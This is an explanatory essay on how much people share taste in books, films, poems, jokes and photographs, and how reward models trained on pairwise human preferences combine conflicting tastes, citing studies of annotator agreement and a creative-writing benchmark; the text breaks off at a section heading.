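A single stranger's star rating of a published book therefore tells you almost nothing about whether you will enjoy it, and extreme perspectivism is about right on that point. But it goes too far as a claim about literary quality. Rosenbusch and Korthals limit part of their conclusion to professionally published books, and even among those, the books' share of the variation in ratings is reliably above zero. Their results don't show how much people would agree about a mixture of good novels and bad first drafts.

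### Films and film critics

People agree more about films than about books. Pascal Wallisch and Jake Whritner surveyed 3,204 people about 209 films released between 1985 and 2004, according to Sloat, in *Why Rotten Tomatoes Scores and Critics Reviews of Movies Clash*. Participants rated the films they had seen, and the researchers also collected ratings from 42 critics and rating sites. The Creativity Post's *Predicting Movie Taste*, a summary by Wallisch, gives these average correlations:

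| Ratings compared | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Two viewers | 0.26 |
| Two critics | 0.39 |
| IMDb, which averages ratings by the public, and a viewer | 0.49 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, which combines critics' reviews, and a viewer | 0.33 |
| Rotten Tomatoes and a critic | 0.55 |

The agreement of 0.26 between viewers is slightly higher than the roughly 0.2 that Leder and colleagues found for abstract paintings, but viewers still disagreed considerably. On a scale from 0 to 4 stars, two viewers' ratings would differ by 1.25 stars on average.

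The higher agreement about films than books may come partly from how the ratings were collected. Wallisch and Whritner asked people about every film they had seen from a list, whereas Goodreads users choose which books to rate. The films on the list also varied in popularity, box office and critical reception. And people may finish more films than books that they wouldn't have chosen, since a film takes about two hours and they often watch it with someone else.

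As with typicality scores for pictures, a large group's average rating should correlate with one viewer's ratings at roughly the square root of the agreement between pairs of viewers. That square root is 0.51 here, so IMDb's 0.49 is almost exactly what we would expect if its users have the same shared taste as the viewers in the survey. It does not mean that people agree more with IMDb's users than with other viewers.

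The critics agreed with one another more than the viewers did, but they didn't predict viewers' ratings better. *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic* (2017), a New York University news item, reports that even Roger Ebert predicted a viewer's ratings no better than a randomly chosen participant did. Rotten Tomatoes predicted viewers' ratings less well than IMDb did, which suggests that critics and the public don't fully share the same taste. Dividing Rotten Tomatoes' 0.33 by the possible 0.51 suggests that the critics' consensus and the viewers' consensus correlated at about 0.65. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because Rotten Tomatoes reduces each review to favourable or unfavourable.

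Sloat suggests that critics may agree because they have had similar training, or because they think only certain qualities make a film good, but the survey doesn't show which is right. Critics also tend to be harsher. *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a comparison of ratings for 680 films, in which professional critics gave the lowest scores, amateur critics gave higher ones, and 169 students gave the highest. Students who had watched more films were harsher than other students. These are differences in the rater effect, so by themselves they don't show that critics prefer different films.

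In the nearest comparison for books, practised reviewers on Goodreads also agreed more than its readers in general. In Toplyn and Amir's *JEST* (2026), seven professional joke writers predicted how audiences would react to AI-written texts, and their predictions correlated at 0.50 on average. But experts may agree less than some research suggests. In *Consensus in the film industry reconsidered*, Dekker and Popik (2013) dispute earlier reports that film-award organisations agree strongly about which films deserve awards.

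### Novels and poems without their authors' names

Ratings of books and films also reflect reputation, because people know what they are rating. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen (2020), in *Results of a Single Blind Literary Taste Test*, tried to remove this influence. They took 250-word passages from eight Dutch novels, reduced the main characters' names to initials, and asked 48 people from their own social network to rate how literary each passage was from 1 to 7. They compared these ratings with a survey of about 14,000 readers who had judged whole novels identified by author and title.

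Both groups ranked the same novel first of the eight and the same one last, but the order in between changed a good deal. Two thrillers by well-regarded authors rose from sixth and seventh in the survey to third and fourth in the blind test, while *Tonio*, a celebrated literary novel, fell from second to sixth. The correlation between the two orders, calculated from the published rankings, is a little under 0.5.

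The thrillers may have done better because nobody knew they were thrillers. In the survey, some readers had explained a low rating by writing that the book was a suspense novel. But the survey's readers were also judging plot and character, which a 250-word passage can barely show. One reviewer had called one thriller's plot predictable, which would count against the novel but not the passage. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen propose to separate these explanations by showing the same passages to two groups and giving only one of them the authors' names.

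The 48 readers agreed more than Goodreads readers do. The average and standard deviation for each passage imply that differences between passages account for roughly 18 percent of the variance in ratings, compared with 3.5 percent for books on Goodreads. Everyone rated the same eight passages, so readers could not avoid the ones they expected to dislike. But four of the novels had high literary ratings in the survey and four had middling ones, which encourages agreement. The readers were also asked how literary a passage was, which people can recognise without enjoying it. Similarly, people in the Vienna experiments agreed that a painting was warm but disagreed about whether they liked it.

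In most of their explanations, readers treated elaborate language as a sign of literature, but they could draw opposite conclusions from the same phrase. In one passage, a woman watching children thinks of herself as "Mrs Pacman" and imagines biting and swallowing. Many readers picked out these lines. One called them surprising and gave the passage 6, while another complained of a hodgepodge of old-fashioned words and modern imagery and gave it 1. A search for striking language would have found the lines that mattered to both readers, but it would not have shown whether they approved.

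The literary critic I. A. Richards ran a more famous blind test in Cambridge in the 1920s. He gave students poems without authors' names or dates, partly so that they would concentrate on the words on the page (University of Cambridge, *Introduction to Practical Criticism*). About 100 literature students wrote down their impressions of 13 poems of varying quality, and Richards concluded in *Practical Criticism* (1929) that a hundred readers had produced a hundred different verdicts.

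A later statistical reanalysis, described in Jacobs, Hofmann and Kinder's *On Elementary Affective Decisions* (2016), contradicts Richards. It combined his data with two new studies of the poems he used, one based on ratings and the other on essays. Readers agreed significantly on 37 of 40 scales, and they agreed very closely on how much they liked the poems.

Richards was wrong if he meant that readers had nothing in common. But statistical significance shows only that agreement was above zero, and Jacobs and colleagues give no correlation between individual readers. If "very high" refers to the reliability of the group's average, individual readers may still have agreed very little. With 100 readers, that reliability is about 0.84 even when two readers' ratings correlate at only 0.05. Richards compared individual verdicts, where agreement that weak would be almost impossible to see, so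 his account and the reanalysis could both be accurate about the same students.

Bredin, in *I. A. Richards and the Philosophy of Practical Criticism*, quotes an account that calls Richards's results horrifying, because students lavishly praised minor magazine poets and failed to recognise the merits of Donne, Hopkins and Christina Rossetti. These students disagreed with the literary canon, but if most of them preferred the magazine poets, they agreed with each other while disagreeing with their teachers.

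Some of readers' shared taste in poems depends on fairly simple features. Jacobs and colleagues describe a study of 57 poems by the German poet Hans Magnus Enzensberger in which the pleasantness and emotional intensity of the words explained 47 percent of the variation in liking. Van Cranenburgh and Koolen cite a computer model that explained 61 percent of the variation in the survey's literary ratings from the text alone. The survey's ratings were averages over many readers, which contain little private taste or noise, and the poetry figure probably describes averages too, so neither figure measures how much individual readers agree.

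### Jokes

Among the datasets of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes that Higashi compared, shared preferences were weakest for jokes. The joke ratings come from Jester, where people rate 150 jokes from −10 to +10. A new person's ratings correlated at only 0.34 with other people's average ratings. Differences between jokes accounted for 8 percent of the variance, and some people's tendency to rate all jokes higher than others did accounted for about 32 percent. The remaining 60 percent was private taste and noise. If the variance from people's overall rating tendencies is excluded, the jokes' share rises to about 12 percent. That is more than twice the figure for books on Goodreads, which Higashi did not analyse.

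*The Relative Importance of Joke and Audience Characteristics in Eliciting Amusement* (Rosenbusch, Evans and Zeelenberg, 2022) reports five studies that found the same order for other kinds of humour. The match between person and joke mattered most, followed by the person and then the joke. According to *Why do people laugh?*, a summary of the same research, if one person gave a joke the top score of 10, there was a 0.11 probability that another person also gave it 10, and a 0.41 probability that the first person gave 10 to a different, randomly chosen joke.

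The "match" in these studies may include noise as well as private taste. Higashi's calculations show how to find private taste in such data without repeat ratings. If a person's ratings of some jokes help to predict their ratings of others, beyond what the average predicts, then their differences from the average can't all be noise. In Jester, using 100 earlier ratings raised the correlation from about 0.34 to 0.47. Squaring these values suggests that the average predicts about 12 percent of a person's variation from joke to joke, and that the person's own ratings add about 10 percentage points. Private taste is therefore at least nearly as large as shared taste, and probably larger, because no method finds all of it.

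An early experiment, Hollingworth's *Judgments of the Comic*, measured the noise directly. Ten women studying psychology at Barnard College sorted 39 jokes into ten piles by how funny they were, once a week for five weeks. Different women's placements of a joke typically deviated from the group's average by 2.1 to 2.3 piles. A single woman's five placements deviated from her own average by about 0.8 piles for the jokes she found funniest or least funny, and by about 1.4 for many of those in between. Variance grows with the square of these distances, so noise probably made up a quarter to a third of the women's disagreement about a joke. Most of the remaining disagreement was stable from week to week, although ten students are too few for a precise figure.

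Some of that noise came from the jokes getting old. Puns, witty retorts and caricatures fell in the ranking from week to week, while naive remarks and accidents that people bring on themselves rose. Hollingworth suggests that a pun has to fool the listener, which it can't do twice, whereas other people's blunders stay funny even when expected. The women who changed their rankings most also tended to be closer to the group's average, perhaps because the whole group was tiring of the same jokes. Repetition can therefore change how people respond to a joke, and perhaps to a detective story, though not to a wine.

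Rosenbusch and Visser (2023), in *Humor appreciation can be predicted with machine learning techniques*, asked 5,473 people in Germany, Britain and the United States about their personality, mood, morals and background, and had them rate ten jokes and humorous pictures. General traits and demographics barely improved predictions of their ratings. Accurate predictions required either the person's earlier ratings or answers to very specific questions about the joke's content, such as whether the person knew *Game of Thrones* well enough to get a joke about it.

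## What an average of many ratings can and cannot predict

Averaging more ratings gives a better estimate of shared taste, but it can't capture the part of a reader's taste that other people don't share. Even a perfect average can therefore predict one person's ratings only up to a limit, which we can calculate from the beholder index.

### How adding raters makes an average reliable

The reliability of an average of n people's ratings is the correlation we would expect between it and the average from another n people rating the same items. Let r be pairwise agreement. If we leave out the rater effect and set the variance of one person's ratings to 1, shared taste has a variance of r, and private taste and noise together have a variance of 1 − r.

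Averaging leaves the variance of shared taste at r, because every rater contributes the same item effects. It shrinks the variance of everything else to (1 − r)/n, because different people's private tastes and noise are unrelated. Reliability is the shared proportion of what remains:

reliability = r / [r + (1 − r)/n] = nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when questions are added. With a pairwise agreement of 0.20, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.6/1.4, or 0.43. With 25 raters it is 5/5.8, or 0.86, and with 47 it is 9.4/10.2, or 0.92. The table adds two other levels of agreement from earlier sections.

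| Number of raters | Agreement 0.05 (books on Goodreads) | Agreement 0.20 (abstract paintings) | Agreement 0.50 (faces) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 47 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that the extra raters resemble the original ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives an example where no such extra raters exist. Researchers who use trained students to judge how aggressive a child is can train more students, but if the raters have to be the child's parents, there are no more to add.

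### Why a high alpha is compatible with little shared taste

Kramer and colleagues explain that Cronbach's alpha is this same reliability, with each rater treated like a question in a test. Alpha therefore rises with the number of raters even if agreement between them stays the same. With 47 raters and an agreement of 0.20, the formula gives 0.92, which matches the alpha for the abstract paintings in Vienna.

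This is why Hönekopp objected to treating a high alpha as evidence of shared taste. Kramer and colleagues note that in his work an alpha of 0.95 was compatible with equal amounts of shared and private taste. If retest reliability is 0.8 and half of stable taste is shared, pairwise agreement is 0.4, and an alpha of 0.95 takes only 29 raters.

A high alpha does mean that another group of the same size would put the items in nearly the same order.

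### The OASIS photographs

OASIS is a public set of 900 photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes. For *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, Brielmann and Pelli (2019) had 757 people in the United States rate from 1 to 7 how much beauty they felt from the photographs. Each person rated one of four sets of 225, and between 104 and 368 people rated each set.

Brielmann and Pelli randomly split each set's raters into halves 1,000 times. The two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but two individuals' ratings correlated at only 0.40 on average. These figures are consistent. Each half contained between 52 and 184 people, and for groups of that size the Spearman-Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.97 to 0.99 when individuals correlate at 0.40.

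The variances imply a similar level of agreement. A photograph's average rating explained 36 percent of the variance in individual ratings, and how generously each person rated overall explained another 14 percent. Excluding that 14 percent leaves 86 points, of which the photographs account for 36, or 0.42.

Brielmann and Pelli nevertheless attribute only 19 percent of the variance to shared taste and 58 percent to personal taste. They get these figures by squaring correlations, which understates shared taste, as it did in the York study of faces. In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 photographs twice in one sitting, and the squares of their retest correlations averaged 0.77, so the average correlation was at most 0.88. Subtracting 0.40 for shared taste leaves up to 0.48 for personal taste and gives a beholder index of about 0.54, well below the 0.75 obtained from the squared figures.

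### How well a perfect average predicts one person

Suppose that so many people have rated the items that their average measures shared taste exactly. One person's stable taste consists of the item effect plus the rater-by-item effect, and only the item effect is also in the average. The correlation between the two is therefore

√(V(item) / [V(item) + V(rater-by-item)]) = √(1 − bi₁)

Adding more raters cannot raise the correlation between the average rating and a typical person's stable taste above the square root of the proportion of stable taste that is shared. Using the variances that Leder and colleagues report for women rating by their own taste, the shared proportion for abstract paintings is 0.460/(0.460 + 1.342), or 0.255, which limits the correlation to 0.51. For faces, the proportion is 1.179/(1.179 + 0.677), or 0.635, and the limit is 0.80.

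For a smaller group, we multiply the ceiling by the square root of the average's reliability. The table shows how well the average of n strangers' ratings would correlate with one woman's stable taste, using the same variances.

| Strangers in the average | Abstract paintings | Faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 25 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
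| Unlimited | 0.51 | 0.80 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few raters. For the paintings, averaging ten strangers' ratings instead of using one stranger's nearly doubles the correlation, while the next ninety raters add only 0.07.

The woman's own previous rating of the same picture predicts her taste better than any of these averages. The correlation between a single rating and the same person's stable taste is the square root of retest reliability. Given these variances, that correlation is 0.86 for paintings and 0.89 for faces. Her previous rating is noisy, but it reflects her private taste, which an average of strangers' ratings does not.

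*The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* describes two laboratory studies in which people judged how much they would enjoy pieces of music and short films. The results supported a model in which the benefit of consulting others depends partly on how diverse they are and how similar their tastes are to one's own. IESE Insight, a business school's publication, summarises the research as showing that almost any outside opinion helps with something unfamiliar, but that someone who knows a thing well does better to ask people with similar tastes.

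The ceilings of 0.51 and 0.80 are for a typical person, but some people agree with others much more than the typical person does, and some much less. About 80 percent of the OASIS raters had an average correlation with other people of between 0.2 and 0.5. If shared taste is the only thing that links one person's ratings to another's, we can estimate how closely each person's ratings would follow a perfect average by dividing these values by √0.40, or 0.63, which gives a range of 0.32 to 0.79.

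### Choosing between two items, or among several

A correlation of 0.51 is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into choices. Take two items at random and ask whether the one with the higher average is also the one this person likes more. If the item effects and private tastes both follow a normal distribution, the probability is

1/2 + arcsin(correlation)/π

For abstract paintings, the arcsine of 0.505 is 30.3 degrees. Dividing by 180 degrees (π radians) gives 0.17. Adding the 0.5 expected from guessing gives 0.67, so the average rating correctly predicts which of two paintings a person prefers 67 percent of the time. For faces, the arcsine of 0.797 is 52.8 degrees, and the average is right 79 percent of the time. A single stranger's rating would be right 57 percent of the time for paintings and 69 percent for faces.

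Suppose someone picks the best of ten paintings for this woman. The best of ten random draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Her stable taste in the paintings has a standard deviation of √1.802, or 1.34 points on the 7-point scale. If she chooses for herself and knows her own stable taste, she gains 1.54 × 1.34, or about 2.1 points, over a random painting.

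If she gets the painting with the highest average instead, its item effect is 1.54 × √0.460, or about 1.0 point, above the mean. Her private taste for it is as likely to be negative as positive, so it adds nothing on average, and she gets about half of what she would gain by choosing for herself. For faces, she gains 1.7 points from the one with the highest average and 2.1 from her own choice, so the proportion is about four fifths. The proportion equals the correlation whether there are ten items or a hundred.

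These results assume that private tastes are unrelated to the item effects and have the same variance for every item. They also assume that the person comes from the same population as the raters and is about as typical as most of them, and that the items vary as much as the ones in the experiment. If the paintings differed less in general appeal, so that V(item) was half as large while the variance of private taste stayed the same, the correlation would drop from 0.51 to 0.38 and the average would be correct about 62 percent of the time. The percentages are approximate because ratings on a 7-point scale can't be exactly normal.

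### When people's preferences are opposed

The assumption that private taste varies equally for every item is often wrong. For example, people disagreed far more about the bull terrier than about the bookshop. In the OASIS data, men's and women's average ratings correlated at 0.94, but women rated 12 of the 14 photographs of nude couples more than a point higher than men did. The pooled average for those photographs is too low for women and too high for men.

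Suppose every reader gives a pleasant story 6 out of 10 and a dull one 4. A third, experimental story gets 10 from the 40 percent of readers who love it and 3 from the 60 percent who dislike it. Its average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 3, or 5.8, so the pleasant story wins with 6. If everyone gets the pleasant story, the average enjoyment is 6, but it rises to 7.6 if the 40 percent get the experimental story and everyone else gets the pleasant one.

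Unlike choices between pairs of stories, average ratings at least reflect how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60 percent think the experimental story is only slightly worse than the pleasant one and give it 5. Its average rises to 7, which makes it the better story for the group as a whole, but 60 percent still choose the pleasant story over it.

### How a reward model combines conflicting choices

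Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of options, without data on who made each choice, ranks the options by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the proportion of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give each option any score.

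Training adjusts each story's score until the story's predicted number of wins matches its actual number. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the story that won most often gets the highest score.

The table applies this to the three stories and adds a case in which most readers love the experimental one.

| Readers' opinion of the experimental story | Average rating: experimental | Average rating: pleasant | Borda count: experimental | Borda count: pleasant | Borda count: dull |
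| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% give it 10, 60% give it 3 | 5.8 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 40% give it 10, 60% give it 5 | 7.0 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| 60% give it 10, 40% give it 3 | 7.2 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

In the last row, the experimental story has the highest average, and 60 percent of readers prefer it to each of the others. The pleasant story still has the higher Borda count, because 40 percent of readers prefer it to the experimental story and all of them prefer it to the dull one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model can get the order wrong in this way even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average rating in every pair.

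Fitting the usual reward formula to the last row gives the dull story a score of 0, the experimental one 1.24 and the pleasant one 1.55. These scores predict that 42 percent of readers will choose the experimental story over the pleasant one and 78 percent will choose it over the dull one, but the actual figure is 60 percent in both cases. The two errors cancel, so the predicted total number of wins for the experimental story is right. A language model that learned only to maximise this score would write the pleasant story.

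The result also depends on which stories people compare. Without the dull story, the experimental one would beat the pleasant one 60 to 40 and score higher, even though nobody prefers the dull story to the pleasant one.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that Borda count favours consensus options, and that this could make a model seem like a "safe average" even without safety training. That is plausible, but Borda count doesn't favour blandness in itself. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an option's Borda count equals its average percentile across people's rankings. A story that everyone ranks in the middle scores about 0.5, while one that 60 percent rank first and 40 percent rank last scores about 0.6. The bland story would beat the divisive one only if most people ranked it fairly high.

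Replacing ratings with percentiles makes strong feelings count for less. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly improves the answers for most users and seriously harms the few who need the money.

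*The Sign Estimator* (2025) reaches a related result for people whose choices are partly random. In its simplified model, training recovers a weighted average of people's preferences, with each person's weight depending on the slope of the curve that converts a difference in liking into a probability of choosing. The slope is 0.25 for someone who is undecided and about 0.018 for someone who likes one option 4 points more than the other and chooses it 98 percent of the time. People with firm preferences therefore get less weight than people who are nearly indifferent.

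### How much enjoyment choices can lose

Changing the voting rule can't completely solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the average ratings from anonymous choices, even with unlimited data. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how much enjoyment people can lose as a result. Their measure, distortion, is the highest average enjoyment any output could give people divided by the average enjoyment they actually get, in the worst case.

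Their proof uses a small group with strong preferences. Suppose enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, and a person who would get 1 from one story and 0 from another chooses the first 98 percent of the time. About 9.4 percent of readers get 1 from one special story and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets 0.05 from each of the other stories and nothing from the special one. The large group's weak preference balances the small group's strong one, so every comparison splits 50-50. But the special story gives readers 0.094 on average, while each of the others gives 0.045. If each reader makes only one choice, nothing in the data identifies the special story, and any method could lose about half of the possible enjoyment.

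At that level of consistency, Gölz and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below about 2.1 when each person makes one choice and there are many options, and that Borda count's distortion never exceeds 4.3. These are worst-case bounds, so they give little indication of how large the loss is for typical stories and readers.

### The case for averaging

If private taste varies by the same amount for every item, as the rating equation assumes, the conflict between choices and ratings disappears. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model then ranks options in the same order as their average ratings, provided that each person's departures from the average are independent across options. Choosing the item with the highest average rating is also the best policy for anyone who must give everybody the same thing and wants the highest average enjoyment.

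Using the average rating is a good policy when nothing is known about the person. Averaging removes the noise and peculiar tastes of individual raters, so it predicts better than a random stranger's opinion, by about ten percentage points for both paintings and faces. Borda count's insensitivity to strong feelings can also be useful because, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

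In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend the usual training method on similar grounds. Gölz and colleagues had shown that when training must also keep the model close to its starting point, the method's worst-case loss can grow exponentially as people's choices become more consistent. Oko and colleagues trace this growth to a mismatch between the outputs people compare and the outputs the starting model tends to produce. When the two match, the usual method comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee.

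Even the response with the highest average rating can be one that many people dislike. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a simple example. Half of the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any single policy for everyone averages 0.5, while giving each half its preferred response averages 1.

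They also tested this with 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees. They simulated one choice per person from the ratings and used the choices to decide how often to serve each coffee. Compared with choosing a coffee at random, two methods that served everyone the same mix raised average enjoyment but lowered it for several groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. For the worst-off group, the best fixed mix would have been 1.28 times as enjoyable as the mix from one of these methods, compared with 1.12 times for random coffee. With a method that took account of people's groups, the ratio was 1.08.

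## How far annotators agree about creative writing, and what reward models learn from them

A reward model can learn shared taste only if the people who label its training data have some taste in common. Annotators usually share a little taste in AI-written stories and jokes. How much of it shows up in the data depends on who the annotators are, what they judge, what training they have had, and which disagreements the researchers discard.

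### Agreement by criterion

*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies how well one language model can convey a criterion, such as whether a joke is original, to another. To compare the models with people, the researchers had a language-model agent search for published figures on human agreement, then checked each figure against its source. They found figures for 679 criteria that models could already convey or seemed likely to convey as they grew. People agreed poorly (a coefficient below 0.4) on 53 percent of these, moderately on 43 percent, and closely (0.8 or more) on 4 percent.

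The 53 percent depends heavily on one source, *Art or Artifice?* (2024), which accounts for 131 of the 357 poor scores. In that study, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues had three experts from a panel of ten apply 14 pass-or-fail tests of craft to each of 48 stories. Many of the other criteria concern news, peer review or mathematics. The table gives the figures closest to AI fiction and humour.

| What people judged | Who judged | Statistic | Agreement |
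| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A story's theme, pass or fail | 3 of 10 experts, 48 stories | Kappa | 0.66 |
| Its ending | 3 of 10 experts, 48 stories | Kappa | 0.48 |
| Its originality | 3 of 10 experts, 48 stories | Kappa | 0.40–0.41 |
| Its characters | 3 of 10 experts, 48 stories | Kappa | 0.31 |
| Which of two excerpts is better | Readers with creative-writing (MFA) training | Kappa | 0.41–0.67 |
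| Which of two excerpts is better | Lay readers | Kappa | 0.08–0.26 |
| How original a joke is | 3 comedians, 240 jokes | Kappa | 0.19 |
| How funny a text is | 7 joke writers, 80 texts | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 |
| Which phrases to cut or fix | 3 writers, 50 paragraphs | Precision of marked phrases | 0.57 |

People agree much more about what a text contains than about how good it is. Trained coders who marked whether television scenes contained parody reached an alpha of 0.82, while the comedians reached 0.19 on originality. But Spangher and colleagues point out that the high figures come almost entirely from trained coders who followed a fixed codebook, so training may explain part of the gap.

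Newer figures come from *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (Singh, Eyasir and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether models write worse stories when a user adds the requirements one at a time. Three unpaid volunteers each scored the same 100 stories from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without knowing which model had written them.

| Criterion | Krippendorff's alpha | Identical scores | Average gap between scores |
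| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Craft | 0.23 | 39% | 0.84 |
| Genre effectiveness | 0.21 | 33% | 0.93 |
| Structure and coherence | 0.20 | 34% | 0.93 |
| Characterization | 0.08 | 31% | 1.06 |
| Originality | 0.04 | 30% | 1.05 |

Two volunteers gave a story the same originality score 30 percent of the time, but the alpha of 0.04 means they agreed hardly more than they would by chance.

Even when raters agree this weakly, averaging their ratings over many stories can show a difference between two groups of stories. The volunteers' average scores for structure were about half a point higher when the model had received all the requirements at once, and the stories written this way won 35 of the 50 matched pairs, with 5 ties.

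### Why percent agreement, kappa and correlation differ

Percent agreement counts how often two people give the same answer, including when they do so by luck. Kappa removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two editors each sort the same 100 stories into publishable and unpublishable, and agree on 82. If each accepts half of the stories, they would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.64. If each accepts 90 of them, they would agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is 0.

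Krippendorff's alpha, which is different from Cronbach's alpha, makes a similar correction and also works with more than two raters and with ratings on a scale. If one rater is simply harsher than another, that lowers both kappa and Krippendorff's alpha but doesn't affect correlation. For example, if one reader gives four stories 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly but never match, and their kappa is −0.23.

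In Toplyn and Amir's study, the professional joke writers' predictions correlated at 0.50 on average, but Spangher and colleagues list the study's alpha as 0.40. Some of the writers probably expected more laughs than others did, which would lower alpha but not the correlation.

Some published coefficients also describe the reliability of averaged ratings instead of agreement between individuals. Spangher and colleagues class agreement about the creativity of poems as high because ten poets who rated 205 poems reached an alpha of 0.83. But that alpha measures the reliability of the ten poets' combined ratings. By the Spearman–Brown formula, it implies a correlation of only about 0.33 between two poets.

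All of these statistics compare ratings from different people, so they can't separate private taste from noise. If we treat Singh and colleagues' alpha of 0.23 for craft as a rough pairwise agreement, the beholder index would be 0.54 if the volunteers were as consistent as experienced wine judges, whose retest reliability is about 0.5. It would be 0.71 if the volunteers' reliability were 0.8. If their reliability were only 0.25, nearly all of their stable taste would be shared. Having each volunteer score some of the stories again would have narrowed this range.

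### Expert and lay readers

The figures for excerpts come from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon's *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025). If each excerpt in a pair is equally likely to win, the kappas correspond to two readers with MFA training picking the same excerpt 71 to 84 percent of the time, and two lay readers 54 to 63 percent.

Writing programmes may teach people to like similar things, or trained readers may just choose more carefully. The study also had people judge which excerpt better imitated an author's style. This question is less a matter of taste, yet lay readers agreed about it no better (0.10 to 0.26) than about quality, while the trained readers reached 0.54 to 0.58. So some of the lay readers' disagreement about quality may come from inattention or from not noticing differences in style, rather than from private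 taste.

A developer who hires experts therefore gets more agreement from the same number of annotators. But the reward model learns the experts' shared taste, which may differ from the public's. Film critics also agree with one another more than ordinary viewers do, but they don't predict viewers' ratings any better.

Replacing people with language models can also produce agreement that people don't share. Spangher and colleagues had one model label texts by some criterion. A second model inferred the criterion from the labels, and the first then applied that inferred version to new texts. Models could convey how many laughs a joke would get, or were on course to as they got larger, even though people agreed little when rating how funny texts are (alpha = 0.12). When AI judges agree, they may share a reading of "funny" that few people hold.

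### WritingPreferenceBench

Reward models can score about 95 percent on standard tests, but Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) suspected in *Beyond Correctness* that the models do this mostly by detecting errors. To test this, they built WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 pairs of English texts and 600 pairs of Chinese ones. Both texts in each pair are meant to be correct and about equally long.

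Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them into full prompts. The benchmark's categories include fantasy, poetry and plays, but also less creative kinds of writing such as product manuals, CVs and meeting minutes. One prompt was for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used for storage. Twenty language models wrote five responses to each prompt, and an automated screen discarded about 15 percent of them for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt.

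Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative and good enough to publish. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. They also excluded pairs with large differences in length, but the preferred English texts still average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at 962 and 792.

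They tested three kinds of judge. A conventional reward model gives each text a score. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing. The third kind is a general language model told to pick the better text.

| Judge | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest score in one language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
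| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

The 81.8 percent that Ying and colleagues report for generative reward models is the score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. The same model scored 73.3 percent in Chinese. The three generative models averaged 64.6 percent over both languages, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

This is also weak evidence for the suggestion that judging style requires explicit reasoning, because the comparison doesn't show why one reward model did well. Another generative model of the same size scored 50.3 percent in Chinese and 56.8 percent in English, and general models that reason before answering did no better than those that don't.

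The results for conventional reward models probably contain an error. AceMath-7B, which Nvidia built for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres, which two different models would almost never produce. Leaving out both rows raises the average only to 54.7 percent. An error would matter more for Ying and colleagues' conclusion that larger conventional models do no better than smaller ones, because Skywork-Gemma-2-27B is their only large example.

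The models also differed in accuracy, which the average doesn't show. RM-Mistral-7B picked the preferred text in 62.6 percent of the 1,200 English pairs, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Some conventional reward models have evidently learned something about what these annotators liked.

The largest differences between genres are less reliable. On Chinese poetry, AceMath-7B scored 18.2 percent and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B scored 81.8 percent. But nearly all the scores in this genre are multiples of one eleventh, so the set probably contains only 11 pairs of poems. If so, AceMath-7B got 2 pairs right and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B got 9.

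### What the filter removes

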